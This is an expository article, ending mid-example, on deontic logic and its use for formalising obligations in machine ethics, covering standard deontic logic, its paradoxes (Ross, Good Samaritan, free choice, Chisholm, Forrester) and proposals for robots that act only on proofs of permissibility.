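# Deontic logic and the formal representation of obligations in machine ethics

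## What deontic logic is and how machine ethics uses it

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and prohibition, and what follows from statements about them. The name comes from the Greek *déon*, "what is binding". If you must return a friend's car by noon, you may not keep it until the evening; deontic logicians try to state the general principles behind such inferences. A norm is any rule that makes something obligatory, permitted or forbidden, whether it belongs to morality, law or an institution such as a hospital. Machine ethics is the study of how to make artificial agents act ethically, and some of its researchers write norms as logical formulas because a program can compute with a formula and a person can inspect it.

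### The three notions and the logic around them

In deontic logic, O means "it is obligatory that", P means "it is permitted that" and F means "it is forbidden that". Let p stand for a sentence, such as "Anna repays the loan", and ¬p for its negation. One of the three notions is enough to define the other two. If we start from obligation, we can define Pp as ¬O¬p (Anna may repay if she has no obligation not to) and Fp as O¬p (she is forbidden to repay if she is obliged not to). If we start from permission, we can define Fp as ¬Pp and Op as ¬P¬p.

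Under these definitions, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, whereas in ordinary speech "you may" often suggests that you may also refrain. Logicians call that stronger idea "optional", which applies when neither p nor ¬p is obligatory.

According to Hilpinen and McNamara's *Deontic Logic* (2012), fourteenth-century philosophers already used the definitions, which they took from the logic of necessity and possibility, where "possible" means "not necessarily not". Leibniz later described the permitted as what is possible for a good person to do, and the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do. The parallel fails in one respect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) notes, because whatever is necessary is true, while people sometimes break their obligations.

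In logic, a formula is a sentence in the symbolic language, built from letters like p and q with signs for "not" (¬), "and" (&), "if … then" (→) and "if and only if" (↔). Deontic logic adds O, P and F. An inference is a step from some formulas (the premises) to another (the conclusion), and a proof is a chain of inferences that each follow a stated rule. An inference is valid if the conclusion cannot be false when the premises are true. A set of formulas is consistent if all of them can be true together.

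"Can" in those last two definitions needs a meaning, and possible worlds supply it. A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every sentence is either true or false. For deontic logic we mark some worlds as acceptable, those in which everybody meets every obligation that holds in our own, and we assume that there is at least one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy then gives the operators these truth conditions:

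| Formula | Reading | Defined from O | True when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Op | p is obligatory | (starting point) | p holds in every acceptable world |
| Pp | p is permitted | ¬O¬p | p holds in at least one acceptable world |
| Fp | p is forbidden | O¬p | p holds in no acceptable world |

A formula is valid if it is true at every world, whichever worlds we choose and whichever of them we mark as acceptable. Op → Pp is valid because we assume there is at least one acceptable world, so if p holds in every acceptable world, it holds in at least one. Op → p is not valid, because Anna may repay the loan in every acceptable world but keep the money in the actual one. Op and O¬p are inconsistent, because an acceptable world would have to be one where Anna both repays the loan and doesn't. Anyone who thinks duties can conflict will object to this last result.

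### Mally, Menger and von Wright

The first formal system of deontic logic, published by the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally in 1926, made the basic mistake of implying Op → p. Mally had been trying to understand the word "self-determination", which was in wide use in 1919, but got stuck on the concept of ought and decided that ethics needed axioms for it. He added five laws to the ordinary logic of "and", "not" and "if". In 1939 Karl Menger proved that these laws imply Op ↔ p, which means that something is obligatory if and only if it is the case.

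In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic*, Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari give a short proof that differs from Menger's and uses three of the five laws. Mally took "p requires q" to mean p → Oq. His first law is that if p requires q, and q implies r, then p requires r. The fourth is that some state of affairs, u, is unconditionally obligatory, and the fifth is that u does not require its own negation. The problem arises because, in the logic Mally used, q → r is false only when q is true and r is false. A conditional with a false first half or a true second half therefore counts as true even if the two halves are unrelated.

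Suppose p is true. Then u → p is true, because its second half is true. Since u is obligatory and implies p, the first law makes p obligatory. Now suppose p is obligatory but false. Then p → ¬u is true, because its first half is false. Since p is obligatory, u requires p, and since p implies ¬u, the first law means that u also requires ¬u. The fifth law rules that out, so p must be true if it is obligatory.

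Menger commented that the sign for "ought" had become superfluous, since one could insert or delete it anywhere in a formula without changing anything. Mally had noticed some related results and thought them very strange, but he defended them as a theory of "correct willing", meaning willing in accordance with the facts.

Hilpinen and McNamara illustrate the problem with Mally's first law using a bad-tempered dog named Brutus. If Brutus is outside, the gate ought to be closed. If the gate is closed, I am not afraid of Brutus. By Mally's law, it follows that if Brutus is outside, I ought not to be afraid of him, which is bad advice if the gate is open. Each of Mally's five principles seemed reasonable to him, but together they erase the difference between duty and fact, which took thirteen years for someone to prove. Hilpinen and McNamara trace this collapse mainly to a confusion of scope.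 Mally's third law makes "if p, then q is obligatory" (p → Oq) equivalent to "it is obligatory that, if p, then q" (O(p → q)), but when p is true, only the first implies Oq. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that modest changes to the laws bring his system very close to today's standard one.

Deontic logic has been studied continuously since 1951, when the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published the paper *Deontic Logic*. He left permission undefined and used it to define prohibition and obligation. Theft is forbidden because it is not permitted, and obeying the law is obligatory because disobeying it is forbidden. His operators applied to kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, whereas Mally's had applied to sentences. Later logicians, and eventually von Wright too, went back to sentences. He also insisted that nothing follows from the performance of an act about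 whether it is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, which is where Mally had gone wrong.

Much of the paper is about how permissions combine. In von Wright's sense, "A or B" is permitted exactly when at least one of the two acts is permitted. But two acts can each be permitted while doing both is forbidden. I may be free to promise you a gift or not, and free to give it or not, yet be forbidden to promise it and then not give it. Permission to do something also doesn't settle whether one may refrain: in a smoking compartment a passenger may smoke or not, while in a non-smoking compartment not smoking is permitted and smoking is forbidden. Von Wright added the principle that for any act, either it or its negation is permitted, and built a purely mechanical truth-table method for deciding whether a formula of his system is a logical truth. Logicians soon recast the subject as a branch of the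 logic of necessity and possibility. The result was standard deontic logic, whose axioms the next section gives.

### The proposal of 2006

Deontic logic can be used to constrain a robot's behavior because it provides a mechanical method for drawing conclusions about duties. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) asked how people could know in advance that a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield would behave ethically. They proposed letting it perform only actions that can be "proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic".

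In their scheme, the human overseers first choose an ethical code. The method is neutral between utilitarian, Kantian and religious codes, and it allows mixtures. Logicians then write the code as formulas, along with general truths about time, events and actions, and particular facts about the place where the robot works, such as the floor plan of the hospital. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, works on all of these formulas together. The system should ensure that robots take only permissible actions and perform every relevant action that is obligatory for them, subject to ties and conflicts among the available actions.

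The robot needs a proof that an action is permissible, and the prover's failure to show that the action is forbidden does not count as one. If the automated methods reach no verdict, the robot must stop and consult its human overseers, who work out the question using interactive proof software.

Bringsjord and colleagues gave three reasons for trying this. First, ethicists state their theories in sentences and use logic to argue from them. Second, logic has worked remarkably well in computer science and AI. Third, a proof that software will behave as expected is a better basis for trust than testing, because it rules out failures that could still occur after any number of successful tests.

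The first reason is the weakest, since a machine might conform to the conclusions of an ethical argument without containing the argument. The third is the most important, and it is sound within limits. A proof guarantees its conclusion only if the premises are true, and some of the premises here describe a hospital ward. People check those premises by observation, which provides the same fallible kind of evidence as testing.

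The paper acknowledges several difficulties. Its two conditions describe a world in which robots never do wrong, and they give no guidance for situations in which people have already broken their obligations. Such situations lead to contradictions in standard deontic logic. Expressive logics are also slow to compute with, though the three researchers expected codes and background facts to stay below about four million formulas, which they thought manageable. Finally, the method cannot be used where humans cannot state a code, and in that case the researchers advised keeping robots out of life-or-death situations.

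### From a written norm to a robot's behaviour

Every system of this type depends on a chain of six links. A ward, for example, might have a rule that nobody may withhold pain medication from a patient who needs it.

1. The norm in ordinary language. The rule may be vague, incomplete or simply wrong; this one leaves open who decides what a patient needs.
2. The formalisation, meaning the translation of the norm into a formula. The formula may not mean what the sentence meant. When Bringsjord and colleagues sketched a formula for Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not harm a human or through inaction let one come to harm, it obliged every robot to prevent every state of affairs injurious to any human, with no mention of whether the robot was in a position to do so.
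3. The reasoner, the program that derives conclusions from the formulas. It may contain a bug or run out of time, or rest on a logic with unwanted theorems, as Mally's was.
4. The description of the situation. If the record wrongly lists the patient as free of pain, a flawless inference produces the wrong verdict. In some cases what matters is also what an agent believes, and *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) offers a logic in which the application of a norm can depend on the agents' beliefs.
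5. The action check, which compares a proposed action with the reasoner's verdicts. An action may slip past it, or arrive under a description that omits the forbidden effect: "reschedule the delivery" may amount to withholding the drug.
6. The behaviour itself. The robot may approve the right action and then drop the syringe.

A proof of permissibility belongs to the third link and assumes that the output of the first, second and fourth is correct. The second link has changed most since 2006, when Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that machines could not work directly with natural language. Language models can now propose a formula for a ward rule written in plain English, but the formula must still represent the rule correctly.

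### Reasoning with norms and merely complying with them

A system can comply with a norm without representing it or reasoning from it. A medicine cabinet that locks itself after the maximum dose does this. Far more capable systems can too, such as a robot designed so that a forbidden movement is physically impossible, or a learning agent trained with penalties until it stops making the movement. A system that reasons explicitly with norms stores them as data, derives what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden in the case at hand, and acts on the result. Its overseers can check which rule led to a refusal and change that rule without retraining the system.

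One machine can combine both kinds. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes an architecture in which an AI planner suggests actions and a separate ethical reasoner assesses them against explicit ethical and legal theories before the machine acts, at least for the most critical actions. The planner may use symbolic methods, learned ones or both. Benzmüller and colleagues hope the planner will itself have sound ethical competence, and treat the explicit reasoner as an added layer of control and explanation. Ethical governors for robots have a similar design.

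Other work relies more on learning. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), a study of how language models judge obligations, cites a 2018 framework by Kasenberg and Scheutz in which agents adapt to norms through interaction instead of following only rules fixed beforehand. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) starts from norms that may come from a deontic specification and converts each into a number for the degree of compliance, so that a controller can adjust its behaviour continuously. An overseer cannot tell from the number alone whether an action was permitted, because someone must first set a further norm for how much compliance is enough.

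## Standard deontic logic and its paradoxes

Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the system that most later deontic logics extend, repair or reject. It adds two axioms and one rule about obligation to the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Some of its theorems sound wrong in ordinary language. Logicians call these the deontic paradoxes, though *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) points out that many are puzzles or dilemmas rather than strict paradoxes. They serve as sanity checks for any system that reasons about norms. These checks matter more for machines than for philosophers, because a machine may act on a counterintuitive theorem.

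### The axioms and rules

In the formulas below, ∨ means "or", and p ∨ q is true when at least one of its halves is. SDL has the following axioms and rules:

- Tautologies. Every formula that is true whatever the truth values of its letters, such as p ∨ ¬p, is an axiom.
- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If "if p, then q" is obligatory and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. If p is obligatory, its negation is not.
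- Modus ponens. From p and p → q, infer q.
- Necessitation. If p is a theorem, then Op is a theorem.

Modal logicians call the system KD, after its axioms K and D. In *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken describe it as a logic of necessity in which "what is obligatory is permitted" replaces "what is necessary is true". D expresses the new principle, since Pp is short for ¬O¬p.

Necessitation applies only to theorems. If it applied to every true sentence, whatever happened would be obligatory, and SDL would collapse as Mally's system did. The rule still makes every tautology obligatory, which von Wright refused to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason for agreeing with him: "nothing is obligatory" seems to describe a possible state of affairs, such as the universe before it contained rational agents, but SDL rules it out. Most logicians tolerate the rule because it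 makes SDL a normal modal logic, and the mathematics of those logics is well understood.

The rule has more serious effects when combined with K. Suppose q follows logically from p, so that p → q is a theorem. By necessitation, O(p → q) is a theorem, and by K and modus ponens, so is Op → Oq. Whatever follows from an obligation is therefore obligatory too. This principle is called closure under consequence ("closure" for short), and all three of the paradoxes below depend on it.

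### A model with four worlds

A model consists of possible worlds, each with its own set of acceptable worlds, also called its ideal alternatives. This set must contain at least one world, but it need not contain the world it belongs to. Op is true at a world if p holds in all of that world's acceptable worlds, and Pp is true if p holds in at least one. The theorems of SDL are exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such model.

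Suppose an office robot has a letter to mail. Let m stand for "the robot mails the letter", b for "the robot burns the letter" and t for "the robot takes the lift". The model has four worlds. In the actual world, w1, the robot takes the lift and leaves the letter on a desk.

| World | m (mails) | b (burns) | t (lift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | false | false | true |
| w2 | true | false | true |
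| w3 | true | false | false |
| w4 | false | true | false |

Let w2 and w3 be the ideal alternatives of every world. At w1, Om is true because m holds in both w2 and w3. The robot is breaking this obligation because m is false at w1. O¬b is also true, so burning the letter is forbidden. Ot is false because t fails in w3, and O¬t is false because t holds in w2, so the lift is optional.

O(m ∨ b) is true at w1, since m ∨ b holds in w2 and w3. P(t ∨ b) is also true at w1, even though Pb is false, since t ∨ b holds in w2.

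The model also shows why D fails if a world has no ideal alternatives. If w1 had none, every sentence would be trivially true in all of its ideal alternatives, so Om and O¬m would both be true, as would Ob.

### Ross's paradox

In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought it obvious, as Danielsson (2008), in *Alf Ross igen*, recounts, that "Mail the letter!" does not imply "Mail the letter or burn it!". The corresponding inference about obligations is valid in SDL:

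1. Om (premise)
2. m → (m ∨ b) (tautology)
3. O(m → (m ∨ b)) (from 2, by necessitation)
4. O(m → (m ∨ b)) → (Om → O(m ∨ b)) (axiom K)
5. Om → O(m ∨ b) (from 3 and 4, by modus ponens)
6. O(m ∨ b) (from 1 and 5, by modus ponens)

The conclusion sounds odd because the robot could fulfil it by burning the letter.

If a machine has to satisfy all its O-formulas together, the extra one is harmless, since the only way to satisfy both Om and O(m ∨ b) is to mail the letter. It becomes a problem when the machine treats each formula as a separate instruction. If the post office is closed, the machine drops Om as unachievable and moves on to O(m ∨ b), which it can still satisfy by burning the letter.

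Counting violations doesn't help either. If the robot's list contains only Om and O¬b, leaving the letter on the desk breaks one obligation and burning it breaks two. If the derived formula O(m ∨ b) is added, leaving the letter also breaks two. A robot that minimises the number of broken obligations then ranks the two actions equally, only because its theorem prover derived another formula.

A programmer might also give the robot a fallback rule: if you ought to do A or B, and you don't do A, then you ought to do B. Persson (2008), in *Alf Ross’ paradox*, discusses this rule together with a version of closure. Together, they lead from "you ought to mail the letter" to "you ought to mail it or burn it", and then, if you don't mail it, to "you ought to burn it". SDL has closure but not the fallback rule. In the model above, O(m ∨ b) and ¬m are true at w1, but Ob is false.

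The fallback rule seems reasonable because people often use "you ought to do A or B" to mean that either will do. Persson (2009), in *Svar till Danielsson om Alf Ross’ paradox*, spells this out as meaning that you ought to do one of the two in preference to anything else, but neither in preference to the other. On this reading, the fallback rule is acceptable, but "you ought to mail the letter or burn it" no longer follows from "you ought to mail the letter".

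*Conditionals and modularity in general logics* (2010) offers a variant with two unrelated duties, to post a letter and to water the plants. By closure, the first duty implies a duty to either post the letter or not water the plants. Under the fallback rule, a robot that failed to post the letter would then have to neglect the plants too.

### The Good Samaritan

Arthur Prior's 1958 paradox concerns a duty that arises from someone else's wrongdoing. Suppose a thief has robbed Smith, so Jones ought to help Smith. Let h stand for "Jones helps Smith" and r for "a thief has robbed Smith".

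1. O(h & r) (premise)
2. (h & r) → r (tautology)
3. O(h & r) → Or (from 2, by closure)
4. Or (from 1 and 3, by modus ponens)

So it is obligatory that a thief has robbed Smith (r). A machine that took this as an instruction would arrange a robbery. If its code also forbids robbery, both O(r) and O(¬r) hold, which contradicts axiom D.

Prior put the Good Samaritan paradox in terms of prohibition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*. If p implies q, then ¬q implies ¬p, so closure gives O¬q → O¬p, or equivalently Fq → Fp. Helping a robbed man implies that there was a robbery. If robbery is forbidden, it follows that helping him is forbidden too. Later variants use the same argument to conclude that the victim may not help herself and that the robber may not make amends.

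Prior's version of the Good Samaritan paradox is more likely to cause failures in a system that vets proposed actions. A hospital robot might refuse to treat an overdose because overdoses are forbidden and treating one implies that it happened.

Some philosophers, including Hector-Neri Castañeda, attribute the paradox to the premise rather than to closure. They regard Jones's duty as conditional: if a thief has robbed Smith, Jones ought to help him. We can write this as r → Oh, which together with r implies Oh but doesn't make the robbery obligatory. This works only if h doesn't imply r. If h means "Jones bandages the wound that the thief inflicted", then Oh and closure still imply that the wounding is obligatory. Chisholm's and Forrester's paradoxes, which the next section covers, show that SDL can't adequately represent conditional duties of this kind.

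*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) proposes another repair. It uses answer set programming, in which a program describes candidate worlds and its constraints discard some of them. Jones's duty becomes a constraint that discards every world in which Smith is robbed and Jones doesn't help him. The program never derives that somebody ought to rob Smith. But it also cannot represent a world in which Jones walks past, and a reasoner needs such worlds to detect broken obligations.

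*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) restricts the inference itself. In its logic, the derivation of "robbed and helped" is a proof, but the part of that derivation that yields "helped" alone is not. An obligation to bring about a whole therefore does not automatically imply an obligation to bring about each part.

### Free choice permission

If your host says "You may have tea or coffee", you normally infer that you may have tea and that you may have coffee. SDL does not support this inference because, as in von Wright's system, P(p ∨ q) means only that at least one of p and q is permitted. In the model above, "the robot may take the lift or burn the letter" is true because the robot may take the lift.

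The obvious repair is to add an axiom, P(p ∨ q) → (Pp & Pq), but the result is disastrous:

1. Pp (premise)
2. P(p ∨ q) (from 1, by closure: an ideal world in which p is true is one in which p ∨ q is true)
3. Pp & Pq (from 2, by the new axiom)
4. Pq (from 3)

Since q can be any sentence, everything is permitted if anything is. It follows that nothing is obligatory, because an obligation to do something excludes permission not to do it. But necessitation makes every tautology obligatory, so SDL with the new axiom is inconsistent.

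A machine could infer too much or too little from a permission that contains "or". Suppose a ward robot may give a patient paracetamol. SDL lets it infer that it may give paracetamol or morphine, and if it treats the derived formula as permission to choose either drug, it might give morphine. Suppose instead that a nurse tells the robot it may use the lift or the ramp, and somebody writes this as P(lift ∨ ramp). The robot that Bringsjord and colleagues proposed could not prove either route permissible, so it would stop and call for help. Writing P(lift) & P(ramp) would solve the second problem, but the person or program translating the instruction has to know that the nurse meant this.

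A speaker who uses "may" with "or" doesn't always mean to offer a free choice. "You may park in bay 3 or bay 4, but I forget which" doesn't let the driver choose between them. Cases like this suggest that hearers infer free choice from the situation and that it isn't part of what "may" and "or" mean. On the other hand, a host who offers tea or coffee and then stops you from pouring the coffee seems to have contradicted himself, not just to have been unhelpful.

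Another reply distinguishes weak permission, the absence of an obligation to the contrary, from strong permission, a positive licence. SDL's P expresses weak permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of action logics in which an action is strongly permitted if performing it is guaranteed to lead to an acceptable world. If tea or coffee is strongly permitted, then so is each drink, since drinking coffee is one way of drinking tea or coffee. "Take the lift or burn the letter" no longer counts as permitted, because burning the letter leads to a violation.

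A strong permission to perform an action also covers every more specific way of performing it. Taking the lift while burning the letter is one way of taking the lift, so a strong permission to take the lift would include it. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) identifies this inference from general to specific actions as the reason strong permission is harder to handle than weak permission. Taken literally, everyday permissions are hardly ever strong in this sense, because they hardly ever describe an action in enough detail to exclude every misuse.

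*Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) proposes a guarded rule, under which we may infer a strong permission to do A from a strong permission to do A or B only if A is also weakly permitted. The rule would let the robot take the lift but not burn the letter. But we must not combine it with a principle that lets us weaken strong permissions by adding options. From a strong permission to take the lift, we could then infer a strong permission to take the lift or do anything else, and the guarded rule would make everything that isn't forbidden strongly permitted.

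A more ambitious approach changes the meaning of "or". Fusco (2015), in *Deontic Modality and the Semantics of Choice*, gives a single account of free choice and Ross's paradox. It starts from cases in which what an agent ought to do depends on what she actually does, and it adopts a generalised "or" that only partly matches the ordinary one. Fusco and Kocurek (2020), in *A Two-Dimensional Logic for Two Paradoxes of Deontic Modality*, supplied axioms for the account, which show how it must restrict free choice. The account fits ordinary speech better than SDL does, but it requires a more complicated logic for "or", one of the most common words in any rulebook. The same two inferences now appear in tests of language models, such as those in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

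### Keeping closure or giving it up

Defenders of closure usually explain Ross's paradox by how people talk. They hold that if John ought to mail the letter, it is true but misleading to say that he ought to mail it or burn it. Someone who knows that he ought to mail it wouldn't say this, because the longer sentence is less informative and suggests that burning the letter would be enough.

Danielsson criticised a version of the view that one should not say "mail the letter or burn it" when burning it is not permitted. He objected that it treats this sentence no differently from "mail the letter or give warning that you won't", and that this is hard to accept in some settings. He attributed the view to Per Lindström, who complained in *Ross’ och Priors paradoxer* (2008) that Danielsson had misread him.

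Even if the explanation is right about conversation, it doesn't solve the problem for a machine. A theorem prover adds O(m ∨ b) to a list without saying it to anyone, so there is no hearer to notice that it would be a strange thing to say. The designer has to specify how the machine should use the formulas it derives.

Vranas (2011) distinguishes whether a command is obeyed from whether it is binding, meaning that you have a reason to obey it. An inference between commands is "obedience-valid" if anyone who obeys the premises must also obey the conclusion. "Mail the letter, so mail it or burn it" is obedience-valid. It is less clear whether a reason to mail the letter is also a reason to mail it or burn it, and Vranas argues that people's intuitions conflict because they waver between two kinds of bindingness.

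This suggests that a machine should use derived O-formulas to check a finished plan rather than to generate one. A plan that violates O(m ∨ b) also violates Om, but satisfying O(m ∨ b) does not show that the plan is acceptable.

The alternative is to drop closure. Neighbourhood semantics does this by giving each world a list of sets of worlds, one for each thing that is obligatory there. Op is true at a world if the set of worlds where p is true is on that world's list. The weakest logic of this type, called E, keeps only the principle that if two sentences are logically equivalent, one is obligatory exactly when the other is.

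Suppose the office robot's list at w1 contains only the set {w2, w3}, the worlds where the robot mails the letter. Then Om is true. The worlds where m ∨ b holds are w2, w3 and w4, and that set isn't on the list, so O(m ∨ b) is false and Ross's paradox disappears. But the set of worlds where the robot doesn't burn the letter, {w1, w2, w3}, isn't on the list either, so the robot can no longer infer from its obligation to mail the letter that it must not burn it.

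Somebody has to restore the prohibition by hand and add others against shredding the letter or otherwise destroying or losing it. The machine needs many of the inferences that closure provides, since written norms rarely list everything they rule out. Danielsson remarks that not much remains of von Wright's 1951 logic without closure.

Some philosophers therefore look for a principle that rejects only the bad cases. Frank Jackson linked "ought" to what would happen if a sentence were true. Mailing the letter would be better than not mailing it. But if the robot is more likely to burn the letter than to mail it, "the robot mails or burns the letter" might describe something worse than leaving the letter alone. A machine using this test needs predictions about its own conduct as well as rules.

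Brian Chellas, who is often associated with minimal deontic logics, also used weak systems of this kind, but his concern was conflict between obligations. A designer should keep the two purposes apart, because a logic can allow conflicts and still contain closure, in which case Ross's paradox remains.

### Obligation as what it takes to avoid a violation

In the 1950s Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently defined obligation in terms of necessity, where □ means "it is necessary that". Kanger introduced a constant, d, which means "all normative demands are met", and defined Op as □(d → p), so p is obligatory if meeting all the demands necessarily involves p. Anderson used a constant, s, for "there has been a violation" or for liability to a sanction, and defined Op as □(¬p → s). The two definitions are equivalent if s is the negation of d.

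The only special axiom in Kanger's system is ◊d, which means that it is possible to meet every demand. Together with the basic logic of necessity, it yields every theorem of SDL, including the paradoxical ones, but the system makes their meaning clearer. O(m ∨ b) now means that the robot cannot avoid a violation unless it mails or burns the letter. This is true, but it does not recommend burning the letter, since what is necessary for avoiding a violation may not be sufficient. Likewise, Pp becomes ◊(d & p), which means that there is some way of doing p without a violation. A machine should not treat this as permission to do p in any way it likes, because other ways of doing p may involve a violation.

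The definition also shows that the Good Samaritan paradox has a faulty premise, O(h & r). This premise would mean that meeting every demand necessarily involves a robbery. But robbery violates a demand, so the premise implies that nobody can meet them all, which contradicts ◊d.

Critics doubt that the definition explains what obligation is. If d means that everybody has met all their obligations, the explanation is circular. Anderson's appeal to sanctions avoids the circularity, but some obligations seem to give nobody the right to punish those who break them. A technical difficulty is that if □ expresses ordinary necessity, so that □p implies p, the system proves O(Op → p), "it ought to be that obligations are fulfilled", which is not a theorem of SDL. A programmer can ignore the philosophical objection because a reasoner needs only a clear test for violations, though writing that test is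 most of the work.

### Axiom D and moral dilemmas

Suppose I promise Jones that I will meet him now and, under pressure, promise Smith that I won't. I seem to have two obligations, Oj and O¬j, where j means that I meet Jones now. By axiom D, Oj implies ¬O¬j, which contradicts O¬j. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so a robot that acts on proofs of permissibility would have a proof that any action is permissible.

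With D, a machine given two contradictory orders can prove every sentence. Deleting D does not solve the problem, because SDL's other principles still combine Oj and O¬j into O(j & ¬j). Every sentence follows from j & ¬j, so by closure every sentence is obligatory, a result logicians call deontic explosion. The machine is then obliged to do everything, and since the negation of each act is also obligatory, no act is permitted.

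Duties that conflict only because of the circumstances, however, are consistent in SDL. For example, a robot may have to be at two bedsides at once, but an ideal world could contain a second robot. A contradiction follows only if we add that whatever is obligatory must be possible in the circumstances, because SDL combines the two duties into a single duty to be in both places.

D is therefore a moral assumption, not just a requirement of clear thinking. Many philosophers believe in genuine dilemmas, in which an agent does wrong whatever she does, and adopting D makes their view contradictory from the start. Ruth Barcan Marcus pointed out that a moral code can be consistent without excluding dilemmas, because consistency requires only that there be some possible world in which people can obey the whole code. For example, a hospital's rules may be consistent because a robot can follow all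 of them on a quiet night, but they may still conflict on a busy one.

The usual defence of D is to read O as "overridingly obligatory". If I have promised to meet you for lunch and my child starts choking, my duty to get the child to hospital overrides the promise, and only that duty gets an O. On this reading D looks true by definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. But somebody then has to do the hard part, deciding which duty prevails, before writing the formula. If neither of my promises to Jones and Smith outweighs the other, neither gets an O, and SDL cannot record that I will break my word to one of them.

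## Obligations that arise when another has been broken

Someone who breaks a promise usually owes an apology, and a borrower who returns a library book late may owe a fine. These duties are contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when someone has violated another obligation. SDL can express the violation as Op & ¬p (p is obligatory and false), but it has no satisfactory formula for the duty that follows. Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with four ordinary sentences, and logicians still disagree about how to represent them.

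### Chisholm's four sentences

Jones's neighbours need help. Let g stand for "Jones goes to help them" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". Here are Chisholm's sentences with their most literal translations into SDL:

1. Jones ought to go: Og.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O¬t.
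4. Jones doesn't go: ¬g.

The English sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. The formulas, however, lead to a contradiction:

5. O(g → t) → (Og → Ot) (axiom K)
6. Ot (from 1, 2 and 5, by modus ponens)
7. O¬t (from 3 and 4, by modus ponens)
8. ¬O¬t (from 6, by axiom D)

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Since O stands outside the conditional in one formula and inside it in the other, the obvious remedy is to move it. That gives four combinations:

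| If he goes, he tells | If he stays, he doesn't tell | Result in SDL |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The four formulas are inconsistent |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | g → Ot follows from ¬g |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | O(¬g → ¬t) follows from Og |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both conditionals follow from the other sentences |

The formula g → Ot follows from ¬g because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. O(¬g → ¬t) follows from Og by closure, because g implies every conditional that begins "if Jones doesn't go". For the same reason, Og implies O(¬g → t), so a program that represented conditional obligations this way would also have a rule that if Jones stays at home, he should tell his neighbours he is coming. SDL can therefore represent the four sentences as consistent or as independent, but not both.

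Dropping axiom D removes the formal contradiction in the literal translation, but Ot and O¬t remain, and together they still make everything obligatory. A subtler problem, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity, affects even the consistent version with g → Ot. Og and O¬t combine into O(g & ¬t), so Jones ought to go and not tell anyone he is coming. *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a clearer example, in which you ought to keep your promise to a friend and also apologise for not keeping it.

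### The gentle murderer

James Forrester's 1984 paradox uses only one conditional. Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he does, he ought to kill her gently. Let k stand for "Smith kills his mother" and m for "Smith kills his mother gently".

1. O¬k (premise)
2. k → Om (premise)
3. k (premise)
4. Om (from 2 and 3, by modus ponens)
5. m → k (a logical truth, since killing gently is killing)
6. Om → Ok (from 5, by closure)
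7. Ok (from 4 and 6, by modus ponens)
8. ¬O¬k (from 7, by axiom D, contradicting 1)

Rules of this kind are common in safety manuals. A hospital robot might have instructions to stay out of the isolation room and, if it does enter, to enter slowly. Once the robot enters, SDL makes entering the room obligatory.

Some replies apply to this paradox alone. Van der Torre and Tan (2000) report in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* that Lou Goble blamed closure, while Walter Sinnott-Armstrong moved the killing outside the scope of O. On Sinnott-Armstrong's reading, there is a killing and it ought to be gentle, but it doesn't follow that there ought to be a killing. This is a plausible account of adverbs, but it doesn't help with Chisholm's sentences, because keeping quiet is not a way of staying at home. McNamara and Prakken see good reason to treat the two paradoxes as one phenomenon, which suggests that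 the problem is how SDL represents conditional duties.

### Ranking the worlds

Von Wright introduced an operator for conditional duties in 1956. The formula O(B/A) means "B is obligatory given A", and logicians call the operator dyadic because it takes two sentences. In 1969 Bengt Hansson defined it in terms of possible worlds. SDL divides worlds into the acceptable ones and the rest, so it treats all violations alike. Hansson ranked worlds from better to worse, so one world with a violation can be better than another. O(B/A) is true if, among the worlds where A holds, B holds in all the best ones. An unconditional obligation OB is short for O(B/⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, so B must hold in the best worlds of all.

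Lennart Åqvist's system E axiomatizes this idea. It is unrelated to the weak neighbourhood logic of the same name. Parent's *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* surveys the family of logics to which E belongs. These logics differ in what they assume about the ranking and in whether a "best" world must be at least as good as every alternative or merely have no better one. E is the weakest of Åqvist's systems and requires no particular properties of the ranking. Benzmüller and colleagues have made it available to general-purpose theorem provers.

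Chisholm's case needs four worlds:

| Rank | World | g (goes) | t (tells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | w1 | true | true |
| Second | w2 (actual) | false | false |
| Joint worst | w3 | true | false |
| Joint worst | w4 | false | true |

All four sentences are true at w2:

- Jones ought to go, O(g/⊤). The best world of all is w1, and he goes there.
- Given that he goes, he ought to tell, O(t/g). He goes in w1 and w3. The better of these is w1, and he tells there.
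- Given that he doesn't go, he ought not to tell, O(¬t/¬g). He stays at home in w2 and w4. The better of these is w2, and he doesn't tell there.
- He doesn't go, ¬g. This is a fact about w2.

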